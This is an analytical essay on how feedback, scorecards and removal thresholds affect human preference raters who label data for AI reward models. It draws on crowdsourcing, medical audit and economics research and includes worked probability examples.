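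Visible gold seems to have worked mostly by reminding workers to be careful, rather than by teaching them. Accuracy held steady when gold items kept arriving. When workers saw all the gold items at the start, their accuracy declined over the following tasks, much as it did for workers who saw none. If the early items had taught them to draw better boxes, they should have kept drawing them, although they could have forgotten what they learned.

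Many workers in the visible gold versions also left after a few tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome this, since careless workers may leave when someone checks their work, but the workers who stayed therefore aren't a fair comparison with the original group. The evidence for the smaller differences is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, because the tests appear to count each submitted photograph as a separate observation, though only 24 people did all the work in the baseline group.

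Hettiachchi and colleagues summarise an earlier, more encouraging study from 2015, in which Gadiraju and others trained workers with gold questions, either before the task or whenever they made a mistake. Training improved performance by 5% and cut the time taken by 40% across information finding, spam detection, sentiment analysis and image transcription. When training happened during the task, every question had a known answer, so every mistake was corrected. A preference rater whose reviewer checks one label in ten would get far less feedback.

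Writing product reviews is closer to preference rating, because there is no single correct review. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (2012), Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to review six products they owned. One group got no assessment. Another assessed each of its own reviews against a checklist, with items such as whether the review compared the product to others. Workers in a third group received a rating, checklist and comments from an expert on the research team while they worked on their next review.

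The same expert rated all the reviews from 1 to 9 without knowing which group a writer belonged to. Reviews averaged 5.69 with no assessment, 6.01 with the expert's feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. The difference between the two kinds of assessment was not statistically significant. Writers who assessed themselves improved by about a quarter of a point with each review. For those who got expert feedback, the estimated gain was 0.10 points per review, with a margin of error that included zero.

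Writers who assessed their own work without expert feedback did at least as well as writers who received it. Requiring people to apply a checklist to their own work might therefore provide much of the benefit of a reviewer at lower cost. It also avoids the question of whose taste the reviewer represents, although someone still has to write the checklist.

Uneven losses of participants seriously weaken these results. Dow and colleagues analysed 49 of the 67 people who started in the group without assessment, 36 of the 73 in the expert-feedback group and only 20 of the 67 in the self-assessment group. They left out plagiarists, people whose assessments came too late and people who quit early. The self-assessment group had the highest average but had also lost the most people. Dow and colleagues acknowledge that assessment may have driven poor writers away.

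The other weakness is that the same person gave the feedback and judged the reviews. Dow and colleagues also had other Mechanical Turk workers judge the reviews, and their ratings showed no significant difference between the groups. These judges agreed poorly with the expert, so they may have been too inconsistent to notice a real improvement. But the writers may simply have got better at writing the kind of review this expert liked. More ratings from the same expert couldn't show which explanation is right.

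### When explanations move labels in one direction

An explanation can also increase agreement by leading annotators to the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) had 11 annotators decide whether each of 200 Instagram posts was sponsored. A ChatGPT model had picked out words that suggested sponsorship and written a short explanation for each post. Seven annotators worked without the explanations and eight with them; four did both. The explanations appeared beside the posts before annotators chose their labels, so the study tested help with labeling rather than feedback on labels.

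When annotators saw the model's explanations, the share of posts on which they all agreed rose from about 46.5% to 54.5%. The share of posts labeled as sponsored also rose, from 54.6% to 59.8%. This shift was in the same direction as the model's lean, since Bertaglia and colleagues had instructed it to favor "sponsored" when unsure, to catch more hidden advertising.

The four people who labeled posts both with and without explanations provide the most direct evidence of the model's influence. They labeled about the same share of posts as sponsored each time, 53.1% and 54.5%, but their majority label matched the model's prediction on 87% of posts with explanations, up from 78.5% without. Two legal experts who saw explanations matched the model on 92% of posts, while two others who did not matched it on 77.5%. With only two people in each group, much of that gap could come from differences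 between the people.

The extra "sponsored" labels may have been correct. Labels from earlier annotators, who used somewhat different definitions, suggested that about 65% of the same posts were sponsored. The correct label was certain only for posts that openly declared an advertisement. Accuracy on those roughly 30 posts rose from 90.6% to 93.8%, which looks like a difference of one post. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that annotators who agree more could be consistently making the same mistake.

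Feedback on preference labels could easily raise agreement without improving accuracy. If a company's reviewers favor long answers and explain their rejections accordingly, raters would agree more with each other and with the reviewers. The company could then report higher quality even if users preferred the short answers.

### Feedback in other professions

Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis, *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 607 measured effects of feedback on performance in laboratory tasks, schools and workplaces. On average, feedback improved performance by a moderate amount, about 0.4 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Some of those are probably due to chance, since small studies of a helpful treatment sometimes find negative effects. Kluger and DeNisi argued that feedback works less well when it draws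 people's attention to themselves and away from the task. By that reasoning, a note that quotes the guideline should help a rater more than a note about how often the rater gets things wrong.

Medicine has a much larger body of trials on audit feedback itself. Health services measure how often clinicians follow recommended practice, for example in prescribing, and send them the results. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, updated its review of these trials in 2025 (Ivers and colleagues, *Audit and Feedback*) and included 292 studies. On average, feedback increased how often clinicians followed recommended practice by about six percentage points. Many of the programs added training or reminders, so the gain can't all be attributed to feedback. The clinicians also mostly knew the recommendations but didn't always follow them, so the trials are better evidence that feedback reminds people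 to apply a clear rule than that it improves their judgment of unclear cases.

Essay rating is much more like preference rating, but the evidence there is weaker. Elder and colleagues, in *Individual Feedback to Enhance Rater Training* (2005), gave raters of a New Zealand university's English writing test individual reports on their severity and consistency. Some raters adjusted and others did not. Knoch, in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Individualized Feedback to Rating Behavior* (2011), followed raters of an English test for health professionals over a longer period and found no clear advantage for those who received regular reports. The raters generally liked the reports, so their opinions aren't a reliable guide to whether feedback helps. These reports summarised many ratings, and comments on individual essays might have taught the raters more.

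### What should carry over to contestable pairs

The findings on knowledge should carry over to preference pairs in which one response is factually wrong or clearly breaks the guideline. The dietitian's corrections and the tip about driveways worked where there was a correct answer and the person giving feedback knew it. But Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagree more often over length and format. A correction about those is useful only if the guideline has a rule for them.

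Even the meal experiment involved a convention as well as facts. Most foods contain a little of every nutrient, so someone has to decide how much is enough to count. The dietitian's feedback taught workers her threshold. This suggests that item feedback can teach a project's rules, even arbitrary ones, as well as facts. It doesn't show that the rules are good, and a reviewer could presumably teach a personal preference the same way.

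Accuracy has to be measured differently for contestable pairs. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an assumption that developers commonly make when they train reward models, which is that each pair has some probability that a person in the population prefers A, and each rater's label is a random draw from that population. If 60% of people prefer the warm response to the neutral one, about 60% of accurate raters should choose it, and the 40% who choose the neutral one have made no mistake.

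Suppose reviewers correct those raters until 90% choose the warm response. The raters' scores rise, but their labels represent the population less well. The reward model described earlier would learn a gap of about 2.2 points between the two responses instead of the correct 0.4. Such corrections are harmful even if every rater understands them perfectly, unless the designers have chosen warmth and want raters to apply that choice.

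The findings on care carry over better to contestable labels. A rater who reads both responses to the end reports their own preference more reliably than one who skims the first lines, whichever response they choose. Checklists could help for the same reason, if raters use them to confirm that they have considered length, accuracy and tone, and the wording doesn't suggest which response these favor. This is only a reasonable guess, because no experiment described here tested whether extra care makes contestable labels more representative.

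Showing raters how others voted helped with the meals because each worker knew something that others had missed. But on matters of taste, other people's votes don't supply missing information, and raters who move toward the majority make the labels less representative. A project could show the spread of votes after factual pairs and withhold it after pairs that depend on taste, if it can tell them apart.

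It is also hard to know whether a rater who accepts a correction on a contestable pair has learned anything. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports experiments in which annotators failed to notice that researchers had swapped their stated preferences. These annotators may not have held firm preferences to begin with, and might accept a reviewer's choice just as easily.

### A test that could show better judgment

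To find out whether feedback improves preference labels, a company would have to score the labels against the judgments of people its reviewers had not trained. It could do this in a randomized experiment.

The company would first have a few hundred raters label the same set of pairs without feedback, as a baseline. It would then randomly assign each rater to one of three groups for several weeks. The first group would get explanations of their rejected labels, the second would learn only that a label was rejected, and the third would get no feedback until the experiment ended. The second group is needed to show whether the explanations matter or just the knowledge that someone is checking. Raters who work together might share what reviewers tell them, so the company should randomly assign whole teams if it can't keep the groups from talking.

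Afterwards, everyone would label new pairs that nobody had discussed, and the company would tell them that these labels wouldn't affect their scores or their work. Some raters would label these pairs immediately and others a few weeks later, to show whether any improvement lasts. The analysis should count everyone who started, even those who left, and the company could pay raters who have quit to complete the final set. Without their labels, the experiment would have the same problem as the product-review study, where the researchers could analyse fewer than a third of the self-assessors.

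Several members of a separate panel would independently label each new pair. They should know the guideline but have had no contact with the reviewers, and they shouldn't know which group any rater belonged to. The company would then compare each rater's labels with the reviewers' and with the panel's.

| Agreement with reviewers | Agreement with the panel | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
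| Rises | Rises | Raters follow the shared guideline or the facts better |
| Rises | Unchanged | Raters have learned the reviewers' preferences |
| Rises | Falls | Raters have adopted reviewers' mistakes or tastes that the panel rejects |
| Unchanged | Rises | Raters judge better, but reviewers are inconsistent or wrong |

The company should compare the changes with those in the group that got no feedback, since raters may improve with practice anyway. It should also report factual, guideline and contestable pairs separately. For a factual pair, an independent check of the facts is better than a vote. For a contestable pair, the company would compare the percentage of each group that chose A with the panel's percentage, because a single rater's agreement with the panel's majority means little.

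The panel should consist of designers who didn't train the reviewers if raters are supposed to apply the designers' taste, or a sample of users if the labels are meant to show what users prefer. The company has to choose the panel and decide whom to exclude before it sees any results, because these choices can change the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators from preference data reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Excluding inconsistent panelists could therefore determine whether the feedback appears to work.

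Panelists make mistakes too, but several of them together make fewer. If each of five panelists finds the right answer to a factual pair 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 94% of the time. Write p for the panel's accuracy and a for the rater's. On a pair with two possible answers, they agree with probability

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

If the rater's accuracy improves by d, agreement rises by d(2p − 1), where p is the panel's accuracy. A real gain of three points would appear as about 2.7 points, so the panel's errors would hide only a little of it. Errors that panelists share are more serious, because adding panelists doesn't remove them. If the panel and the reviewers share a mistaken belief, raters who adopt it will appear to have improved.

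The number of raters needed depends on how large an effect the company wants to detect. Suppose raters average 75% on the final set, their true accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of six points, and each labels 100 pairs. The company would then need about 95 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gain at the 5% significance level. Allowing for the panel's mistakes raises that to about 120. About 20 raters per group would be enough to detect a gain as large as the 7.5 points in the meal experiment. An experiment with 17 people per group, like the one on sidewalks, would probably miss a modest improvement in learning.

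A large platform can easily find that many raters, so the panel is the main cost. If all raters labeled the same 100 test pairs, five panelists would need to produce only 500 labels, however many raters took part. A useful test would need more pairs, though, to cover a project's range of prompts. A platform that doesn't want to deny anyone feedback could give it to a random half of its raters first and to the rest a month later, as long as everyone labeled the test pairs before the second group received feedback.

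## Scorecards and removal thresholds

Companies that have never run such an experiment still score every rater on a scorecard. The scorecard costs them almost nothing because the reviewers' verdicts already exist, and many companies use it to decide which raters to keep.

### How verdicts become a score

A rater's score is the share of their checked labels that reviewers accepted, so it depends on which checks the platform counts. Suppose reviewers accepted 45 of a rater's first 50 audited labels and 35 of the next 50. The score is 80% over all 100 labels but 70% over the last 50. A platform that removes raters below 80% would keep this rater if it counted every check and remove them if it counted only the last 50.

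A rater's measured acceptance rate also depends on how reviewers pick labels to check. A random sample gives a fair estimate. A reviewer who mostly opens labels that look odd will reject more, and raters whose taste differs from the reviewer's produce more labels that look odd.

A score also combines a rater's results on clear and contestable pairs. Let c be the share of a rater's pairs that are contestable, a the reviewer's acceptance rate on the other, clear pairs, and t the acceptance rate on the contestable ones. The expected score is

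(1 − c)a + ct.

Here a mostly reflects care, knowledge and grasp of the guideline, while t reflects how often the two people happen to prefer the same response.

### From a low score to lost work

A platform can respond to a low score in stages. It can warn the rater, offer them fewer tasks, suspend them until they pass a test, or remove them from the project or the whole platform. Raters often don't know what scores trigger these actions.

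AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them. (AWU-CWA is a union of workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and TechEquity is an advocacy group.) Only 14% of respondents thought their employer had made the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, 88% of them without pay. The survey doesn't show how many of the suspensions resulted from low scores.

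The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so unhappy workers may be over-represented. Respondents also did many kinds of data work, including search rating and content moderation. The percentages therefore aren't estimates for preference raters, but the interviews show how scores work in practice. One worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, said raters had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that didn't cover many of the responses they rated. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said a reviewer without that expertise had marked them down. Managers often avoided dealing with appeals and told workers to treat the score as "a numbers game" and raise their average with more good work.

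To make up for one rejection, a rater needs four accepted labels if the removal threshold is 80% acceptance, and 33 if it is 97%. A rater may therefore need hours of flawless work to make up for a reviewer's mistake, and an expert whose labels generalists keep rejecting may never get back above the threshold.

The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025) is a first-person account by a freelance editor who worked for a large annotation company until September 2025. The company reviewed and audited every task, tracked quality and speed, and threatened to take people off projects if either fell too low. The writer's team leader once told them that their quality was high but their speed counted against them. The writer never found out how the company measured speed or what speed to aim for. Much of the work they describe was writing prompts and model answers rather than rating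 preferences. Projects ended without warning for reasons unrelated to anyone's score, so a worker who lost access couldn't easily tell whether a low score was the reason.

### Removal by bad luck

Suppose that, in the long run, a reviewer would accept 85% of a rater's labels. The reviewer checks 20 of them, and the platform removes anyone who scores below 80%, which means anyone with five or more rejections. The probability of exactly k rejections is

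P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(20−k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k labels fail. The probability of removal is then

1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)] = 1 − (0.039 + 0.137 + 0.229 + 0.243 + 0.182) ≈ 0.17.

A rater who is comfortably above the threshold therefore has a 17% chance of being removed from the project, while a rater with a true rate of 70% has about a 24% chance of passing. If the platform also removes people who score exactly 80%, the first rater's chance of removal rises to 35%.

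Repeating the check increases the risk of removal. If the platform starts a new count of 20 labels every week, the 85% rater has a 53% chance of removal within four weeks. Larger samples reduce the risk slowly, and with 100 checked labels the same rater still has about a 7% chance of removal.

The problem is more serious when the threshold is high or the pairs are hard to judge. A rater with a true rate of 97% who must score at least 97% on 20 labels can't have any rejected, and would fail 46% of the time. Researchers on OpenAI's summary project agreed with each other 73% of the time, so with an 80% threshold, one of them would have failed a colleague's check of 20 labels about two times in three.

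### The selection effect

Suppose a project has 100 raters and one reviewer, and 70 of the raters share the reviewer's taste. Thirty percent of the items are contestable and the rest are clear. Every rater agrees with the reviewer on 95% of the clear items. On the contestable items, the 70 agree 90% of the time and the other 30 agree 50% of the time.

The expected scores are

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 90% = 93.5% for the 70, and 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50% = 81.5% for the 30.

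The average for the pool is 89.9%. If the platform removes the 30 raters whose expected scores are below 85%, the average rises to 93.5%. The company could report a gain of 3.6 points, but this is a selection effect, meaning that the average rises only because of who left. The remaining raters judge no better than before, and agreement on clear items stays at 95%.

However, the share of labels on contestable items that match the reviewer's choice rises from 78% before the cut to 90% after it. If the reviewer consistently prefers warm responses to neutral ones, the reward model's score gap between them settles at the log-odds of the split, so it grows from ln(0.78/0.22) ≈ 1.27 to ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20.

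The chatbot can exaggerate this change. A common training method rewards high-scoring responses and penalises the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour. In theory, it multiplies the odds of giving one response rather than another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot originally gave warm and neutral answers equally often and β is 0.5. It would then give the warm answer about 93% of the time if trained on the full pool's labels and about 99% if trained on the reduced pool's. If the original 100 raters were a fair sample of users, 22% of users' choices would favour the neutral answer.

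Removing raters whose agreement with a reviewer falls below a threshold works as a hiring test if the raters' job is to apply the designers' taste and the reviewer shares that taste. But if the labels are supposed to show what the public prefers, removing those raters discards part of the evidence.

The minority raters in this example can hardly avoid removal by being more careful. If they agree with the reviewer on half of the contestable items, they need to match the reviewer on every clear item to reach 85%. A rater who shares the reviewer's taste can reach 85% while getting 17% of the clear items wrong.

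Whether a rater falls below a threshold also depends on the share of contestable items. Careful raters who agree with the reviewer on only half of the contestable items fall below an 85% threshold when those items make up more than 22% of their work. Raters disagreed on more than 22% of items in both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, although some of those disagreements involved plain errors and so don't count as contestable.

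Real platforms estimate each rater's score from a sample of labels, so the scores are noisy and the effect is weaker at first. If the reviewer checks 50 random labels per rater, an 85% threshold removes about one of the 70 raters and 22 of the 30. Support for the reviewer's choice on contestable items then rises to about 86%, and the reward model's gap rises to about 1.8. Each further round of checks moves both figures closer to those in the simple example.

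Removing low scorers can raise the average score even when all the raters are identical. Suppose every rater has a true rate of 85% and the platform removes those who score below 80% on 20 labels. The remaining raters' recorded average is 87.6%, because the platform has discarded the unlucky results. At the next check, they will average 85% again.

A company can check for both kinds of false improvement by following the same people over time. If the raters who stayed score no higher than they did before the removals, the increase in the average came from selection. To avoid counting luck, the company should compare their scores on checks that it didn't use to decide who stayed.

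### Filters that don't use a reviewer's taste

Some projects remove annotators without measuring whether they agree with a reviewer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Alignment Dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The team told annotators to choose the best of four responses based on their own opinion and to ignore what the company might value. It removed more than 350 people who failed multiple quality or performance checks.

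One check was an attention test in which only one of the four responses was relevant. For example, a user asks for an essay for a school science project, and the irrelevant responses are a recipe, a joke and a text about a Mediterranean cruise. The team removed annotators who failed two or more of these tests during training. It also organised annotators into queues of 500, and each queue had to pass at least 85% of its attention tests as a group before starting the main work. A queue could reach 85% because its members became more attentive or because the least attentive had left, and the published figures don't show which.

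Auditors also rated the annotators' written reasons as high, medium or low quality. Two people who chose opposite responses could both pass, because auditors judged the explanation and not the choice. In the main phase, the team removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, pasted in text or appeared to use AI to write them.

These checks leave much more room for different tastes than a reviewer's verdict does, but they can still exclude some kinds of annotators. Annotators in every country had to write their explanations in English so that the vendor's managers could audit them. Someone with firm preferences but weak written English might have failed. Zhang, Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not represent places where people don't speak English.

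*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a similar approach in a different labeling task, judging whether tweets were offensive. Each batch of 40 questions included one attention check, two repeated tweets and two tweets on which the researchers expected no disagreement. They discarded any batch with two or more of these five answered wrong, which removed 12% of the data. Five questions can be enough because someone who answers each correctly 95% of the time would lose a batch only about 2% of the time, while someone with a 50% chance on each would lose it 81% of the time. Even 20 reviewer verdicts on contestable pairs give far less information about a rater's care.

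Filtering raters for consistency can also change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators who gave different ratings to similar prompts, without using reviewers' opinions, and this flipped 18.6% of majority harm judgments. The more consistent half of the annotators rated content as more harmful, so removing the rest made the data stricter.

That result has several possible explanations. Inconsistent annotators may have been paying less attention, so that removing them corrected the data, or they may have been more tolerant people with less settled views, so that the filter discarded a real point of view. The scale may also have contributed, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained very little of the difference between annotators, which is evidence that the filter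 did not simply remove one social group. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

### The case for thresholds

Careless and dishonest raters damage preference data, and removal thresholds catch many of them. Suppose careful raters choose the better response in a clear pair 95% of the time. If one rater in ten guesses at random, the better response gets only 90.5% of the labels, and the reward model's gap between the two responses shrinks from 2.94 to 2.25. Removing the guessers restores the gap. Explanations wouldn't much improve the labels of raters who never read the responses, and honest raters would be right to resent competing with them for tasks.

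A threshold can also make raters more careful because they expect consequences, though the threat may change how the remaining raters judge. There is little direct evidence on how much thresholds help. The experiment on drawing boxes around faces, for instance, combined blocking with several other changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of blocking.

The table shows what happens to five kinds of rater, assuming that 30% of pairs are contestable and the reviewer checks 50 random pairs from each rater. In the last column, the reviewer checks 50 clear pairs instead.

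| Rater | Accepted on clear / contestable pairs | Expected score | Chance of removal below 85% | Chance of removal below 65% | Chance of removal below 85%, clear pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the reviewer's taste | 95% / 90% | 93.5% | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Careful, different taste | 95% / 50% | 81.5% | 73% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Makes more mistakes, shares the reviewer's taste | 83% / 90% | 85.1% | 47% | Under 1% | 63% |
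| Guesses on 40% of pairs, otherwise like the first rater | 77% / 74% | 76.1% | 94% | 4% | 92% |
| Guesses on every pair | 50% / 50% | 50% | Almost 100% | 98% | Almost 100% |

A low threshold removes people who click at random and keeps careful raters whatever their taste, but it misses people who skim. A high threshold removes the skimmers but also most of the careful raters who disagree with the reviewer. It is also more likely to remove a careful rater with a different taste than a rater who shares the reviewer's taste but makes more than three times as many mistakes on clear pairs.

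The high threshold can remove more careful raters than careless ones, even when fraud is common. Suppose ten of 100 new raters guess on every pair, and the other 90 are careful, split 70 to 30 by taste as before. A cut at 85% removes all ten guessers and about 20 careful raters with a different taste. No guessers remain at the second check, so everyone removed from then on is careful. A cut at 65% removes nearly all the guessers and almost nobody else.

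A removal threshold should mainly remove careless raters when the project has many of them, the pairs are clear, and the threshold is well below the score of a careful rater who disagrees with the reviewer. It should mainly remove raters whose taste differs from the reviewer's when many pairs are contestable and the threshold is high, especially after the first checks have removed the worst raters. When reviewers check only about 20 labels per rater and most raters are near the threshold, who gets removed is mostly luck.

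Scoring raters only on clear pairs avoids most of the risk of counting differences in taste as errors, if the company can identify those pairs. It could use pairs on which several independent raters all agreed, though they may share a taste or a mistake. Very obvious tests reduce that risk further but catch fewer careless raters, because someone skimming can still tell an essay from a recipe. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

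### How many labels a reviewer has to check

*How Humans Help LLMs* contains a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The probability that the rater and the reviewer agree is

(1 + sη)/2,

where s measures how strongly the two lean the same way when both are careful. On a single pair, s is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p is the probability that a careful rater chooses response A, and q is the probability that the reviewer does. The model uses the average across pairs. If p and q are both 0.6, then s is only 0.04, so a careful rater would agree with the reviewer 52% of the time and a coin would agree 50% of the time.

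Suppose a company wants to distinguish a fully careful rater from one who guesses on a fifth of pairs, and accepts wrongly failing 5% of careful raters and passing 20% of the guessers. On clear pairs with s = 0.9, the careful rater's expected score is 95% and the guesser's is 86%, so the company needs about 50 checks per rater. On less clear pairs with s = 0.3, the expected scores are 65% and 62%, and the company needs about 1,600 checks per rater.

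The researchers' own estimates use different criteria and come from four public preference datasets. On three of them, even a test given the true preference probabilities would need 100 to 500 checked labels per rater. It would need far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. The researchers point out that a company whose raters label 1,000 pairs a week would have to check a few hundred per rater, so it might as well pay the reviewers to do the labeling.

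In this model, a threshold on the score is the best possible test if the company knows s and its only data on the rater is the record of agreements. Without s, the company can't tell whether 65% is a poor score or the best a careful rater could achieve. A platform that applies one threshold to every project assumes that s is the same for all of them.

The researchers recommend showing raters some pairs twice and checking whether they make the same choice. This check doesn't depend on a reviewer's taste, and it works equally well on contestable pairs if careful raters repeat their choices. In one set of calculations, the researchers assume that a careful rater would do so 99% of the time, which means a rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs would match their earlier choice about 89% of the time.

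The 99% figure looks optimistic. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20% of pairs of near-identical items in one dataset, and in 36% of pairs of similar prompts in another. Score differences don't translate directly into changed choices, but a consistency threshold near 99% would probably remove many honest raters. Repeated pairs also can't detect a rater who always picks the longer response.

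### Paying by score instead of removing

*How Humans Help LLMs* also compares paying a bonus to every rater whose score on checks passes a threshold with making pay rise in proportion to that score. The paper examines how close each scheme comes to the result the company would get if it could see every rater's effort directly.

As the number of checked labels n grows, the company's shortfall falls roughly as 1/n under proportional pay, but only as 1/√(n log n) under the threshold bonus. Checking four times as many labels would cut the shortfall to about a quarter under proportional pay, but only to a little under half under the bonus.

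The difference arises because raters dislike risk. Under a threshold, one unlucky rejection can cost a rater the whole bonus, so the company has to pay more to make up for the risk. The incentive is also strongest near the threshold, and a rater far above or below it gains little from trying harder. Removal is a harsher version of the same scheme, because a rater who falls below the threshold loses all future income from the project.

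These results are theorems and simulations, and the researchers didn't test the payment schemes on real raters. Proportional pay also wouldn't remove the taste problem if a reviewer set the score, since the 30 minority raters in the earlier example would earn less for equally careful work. The model assumes that raters can change only how often they pay attention, but real raters can also raise their scores by working out which answers their reviewer accepts.

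## Raters who predict the reviewer instead of judging the responses

A rater who has learned a reviewer's habits can label a pair by judging which response is better or by predicting which one the reviewer will accept. Reviewer prediction means submitting the predicted choice, whatever the rater's own judgment. The two methods usually give the same label, but when they differ, the scorecard favours the prediction, because it counts accepted labels and nobody records what the rater believed.

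Raters can start predicting the reviewer in good faith. After a reviewer rejects several short responses that a rater chose, the rater may conclude that they are supposed to prefer long answers, and may not notice that they have stopped comparing the responses.

### When the two answers differ

In an invented example, a reviewer judges quality correctly on most items, but reads a share w of them too quickly and picks the longer response. The rater can't tell beforehand which items those will be. On one pair, the rater thinks the shorter response is better, with confidence c. If c is 0.8, they expect to be right on eight out of ten such pairs.

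The reviewer will accept the shorter response only if they judge this pair on quality and the shorter response really is better, which has probability (1 − w)c. In every other case they will accept the longer one. The shorter response is therefore the safer label only if

(1 − w)c > ½, or c > 1 / (2(1 − w)).

At w = 0.3, a rater who wants to pass review should switch to the longer response whenever their confidence in the shorter one is below about 0.71. Labels on close calls change at lower values of w, while a rater who is 95% sure of the shorter response should keep that label until w reaches about 0.47. If the rater already favours the longer response, the reviewer's habit makes that label more likely to pass, so the distortion always favours longer responses.

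The table assumes that each response is equally likely to look better to the rater and that the rater's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

| Share of items judged on length (w) | Confidence needed to keep the shorter response | Judgments for the shorter response that flip | Reviewer picks the longer response | Predicting rater picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 11% | 55% | 56% |
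| 0.2 | 0.63 | 25% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 43% | 65% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 67% | 70% | 83% |
| 0.5 | None is enough | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The predicting rater chooses long responses more often than the reviewer does, because length decides only some of the reviewer's close calls but all of the rater's. At w = 0.3, predicting instead of judging raises the rater's acceptance rate from 67.5% to about 71%, which would appear as an improvement on the company's scorecard. The share of labels that pick the better response falls from 75% to about 70%.

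The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the reviewer also errs on 10% of the items they judge on quality, the rater needs a confidence of 0.77 to keep the shorter response. Raters who dislike submitting labels they don't believe will flip less, and one who values honesty as much as a ten-percentage-point difference in the chance of passing will keep the shorter response at a confidence of 0.64 or higher. But if the rater can tell which items the reviewer will skim, such as pairs of very long documents, even their most certain judgments should flip on those items.

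Raters can discover a habit like this without explanations. In the example, the reviewer rejects about 47% of an honest rater's short choices and 17% of their long ones. After 40 checks, half on each kind, the rater would typically have nine or ten rejections on short choices and three or four on long ones.

### Yes-men and known audiences

Economists have described the same problem in firms. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers who are evaluated subjectively have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion. This is true even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery, because the firm has to get workers to make an effort and can measure that effort only by the supervisor's opinion.

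Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model. A boss wants to estimate a number X. An employee can get a signal about X, which is more accurate the harder they work. The boss also has a rougher estimate, B. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can only reward the employee for reporting something close to B. An employee who knows nothing else about B should report their honest estimate of X, because that is also their best guess at B. An employee who knows that the boss tends to guess high should add the boss's usual error to the report. The firm gains nothing from the effort the employee spends studying the boss.

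In a rating project, X is the better response and B is the reviewer's opinion. The model applies best to pairs that will be checked only against the reviewer's opinion. It applies much less to questions whose answers the reviewer can look up, such as the boiling point of water.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without incentive contracts, since workers who gain nothing from agreement are free to be honest. For a rating company, that would mean paying a flat rate and not removing people for low scores, so it would lose the threshold's effect on careless raters. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that an optimally designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can secure both effort and honesty. A rule that removes anyone below 80% agreement is much cruder than that contract, so raters may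 be predicting the reviewer because the scoring is crude, not because their work is checked.

In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reached a similar conclusion from experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to an audience. People who knew the audience's views tended to save effort by adopting a position the audience would like. People who didn't know those views tended to think harder and more self-critically, but only if they learned before forming an opinion that they would be accountable. They also had to see the audience as well informed, interested in accuracy, entitled to ask for their reasons, and more concerned with how they reached a judgment than with the judgment itself.

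Few of these studies involved anything like paid rating, where a rater answers to the same reviewer hundreds of times and soon learns that reviewer's views. Still, the findings support having reviewers assess a rater's reasons and accept either choice, as the auditors of the Community Alignment Dataset did.

*Why Yes Men* concludes from the economic model that a boss who wants honest effort should hide their own opinion until the last possible moment. It adds that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One explanation it offers is that their own bosses judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. A platform that scored reviewers on how often they and their raters agree would give reviewers the same reason to make their preferences clear.

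### Paying people to agree

Some platforms have no reviewer and instead compare raters with each other. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) analysed what people report when their pay depends only on how closely their answers match. Their main example is the ESP game, in which two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the other player may not know the species.

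Waggoner and Chen proved that paying two people for agreement gives them a strict incentive to report their common knowledge, as long as each expects the other to do the same. Common knowledge means what both people know, know that the other knows, and so on, so it excludes anything only one of them has noticed. Waggoner and Chen also proved that no payment scheme can guarantee more than this when nobody can verify the answers, unless the designer assumes something about what each person knows. This limit doesn't apply to gold items on matters of fact, because the project team can verify the answers.

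One of their examples can be adapted to preference labels. A rater compares a long response with a short one. In 40% of cases the long response is sound and better. In 35% it contains a subtle error and in 25% a glaring one, and either error makes the short response better. The rater always notices when there is an error but can't tell whether it is subtle or glaring. The reviewer notices only glaring errors. When the reviewer sees no error, the long response is more likely to be the better one (53% to 47%), so the reviewer picks it.

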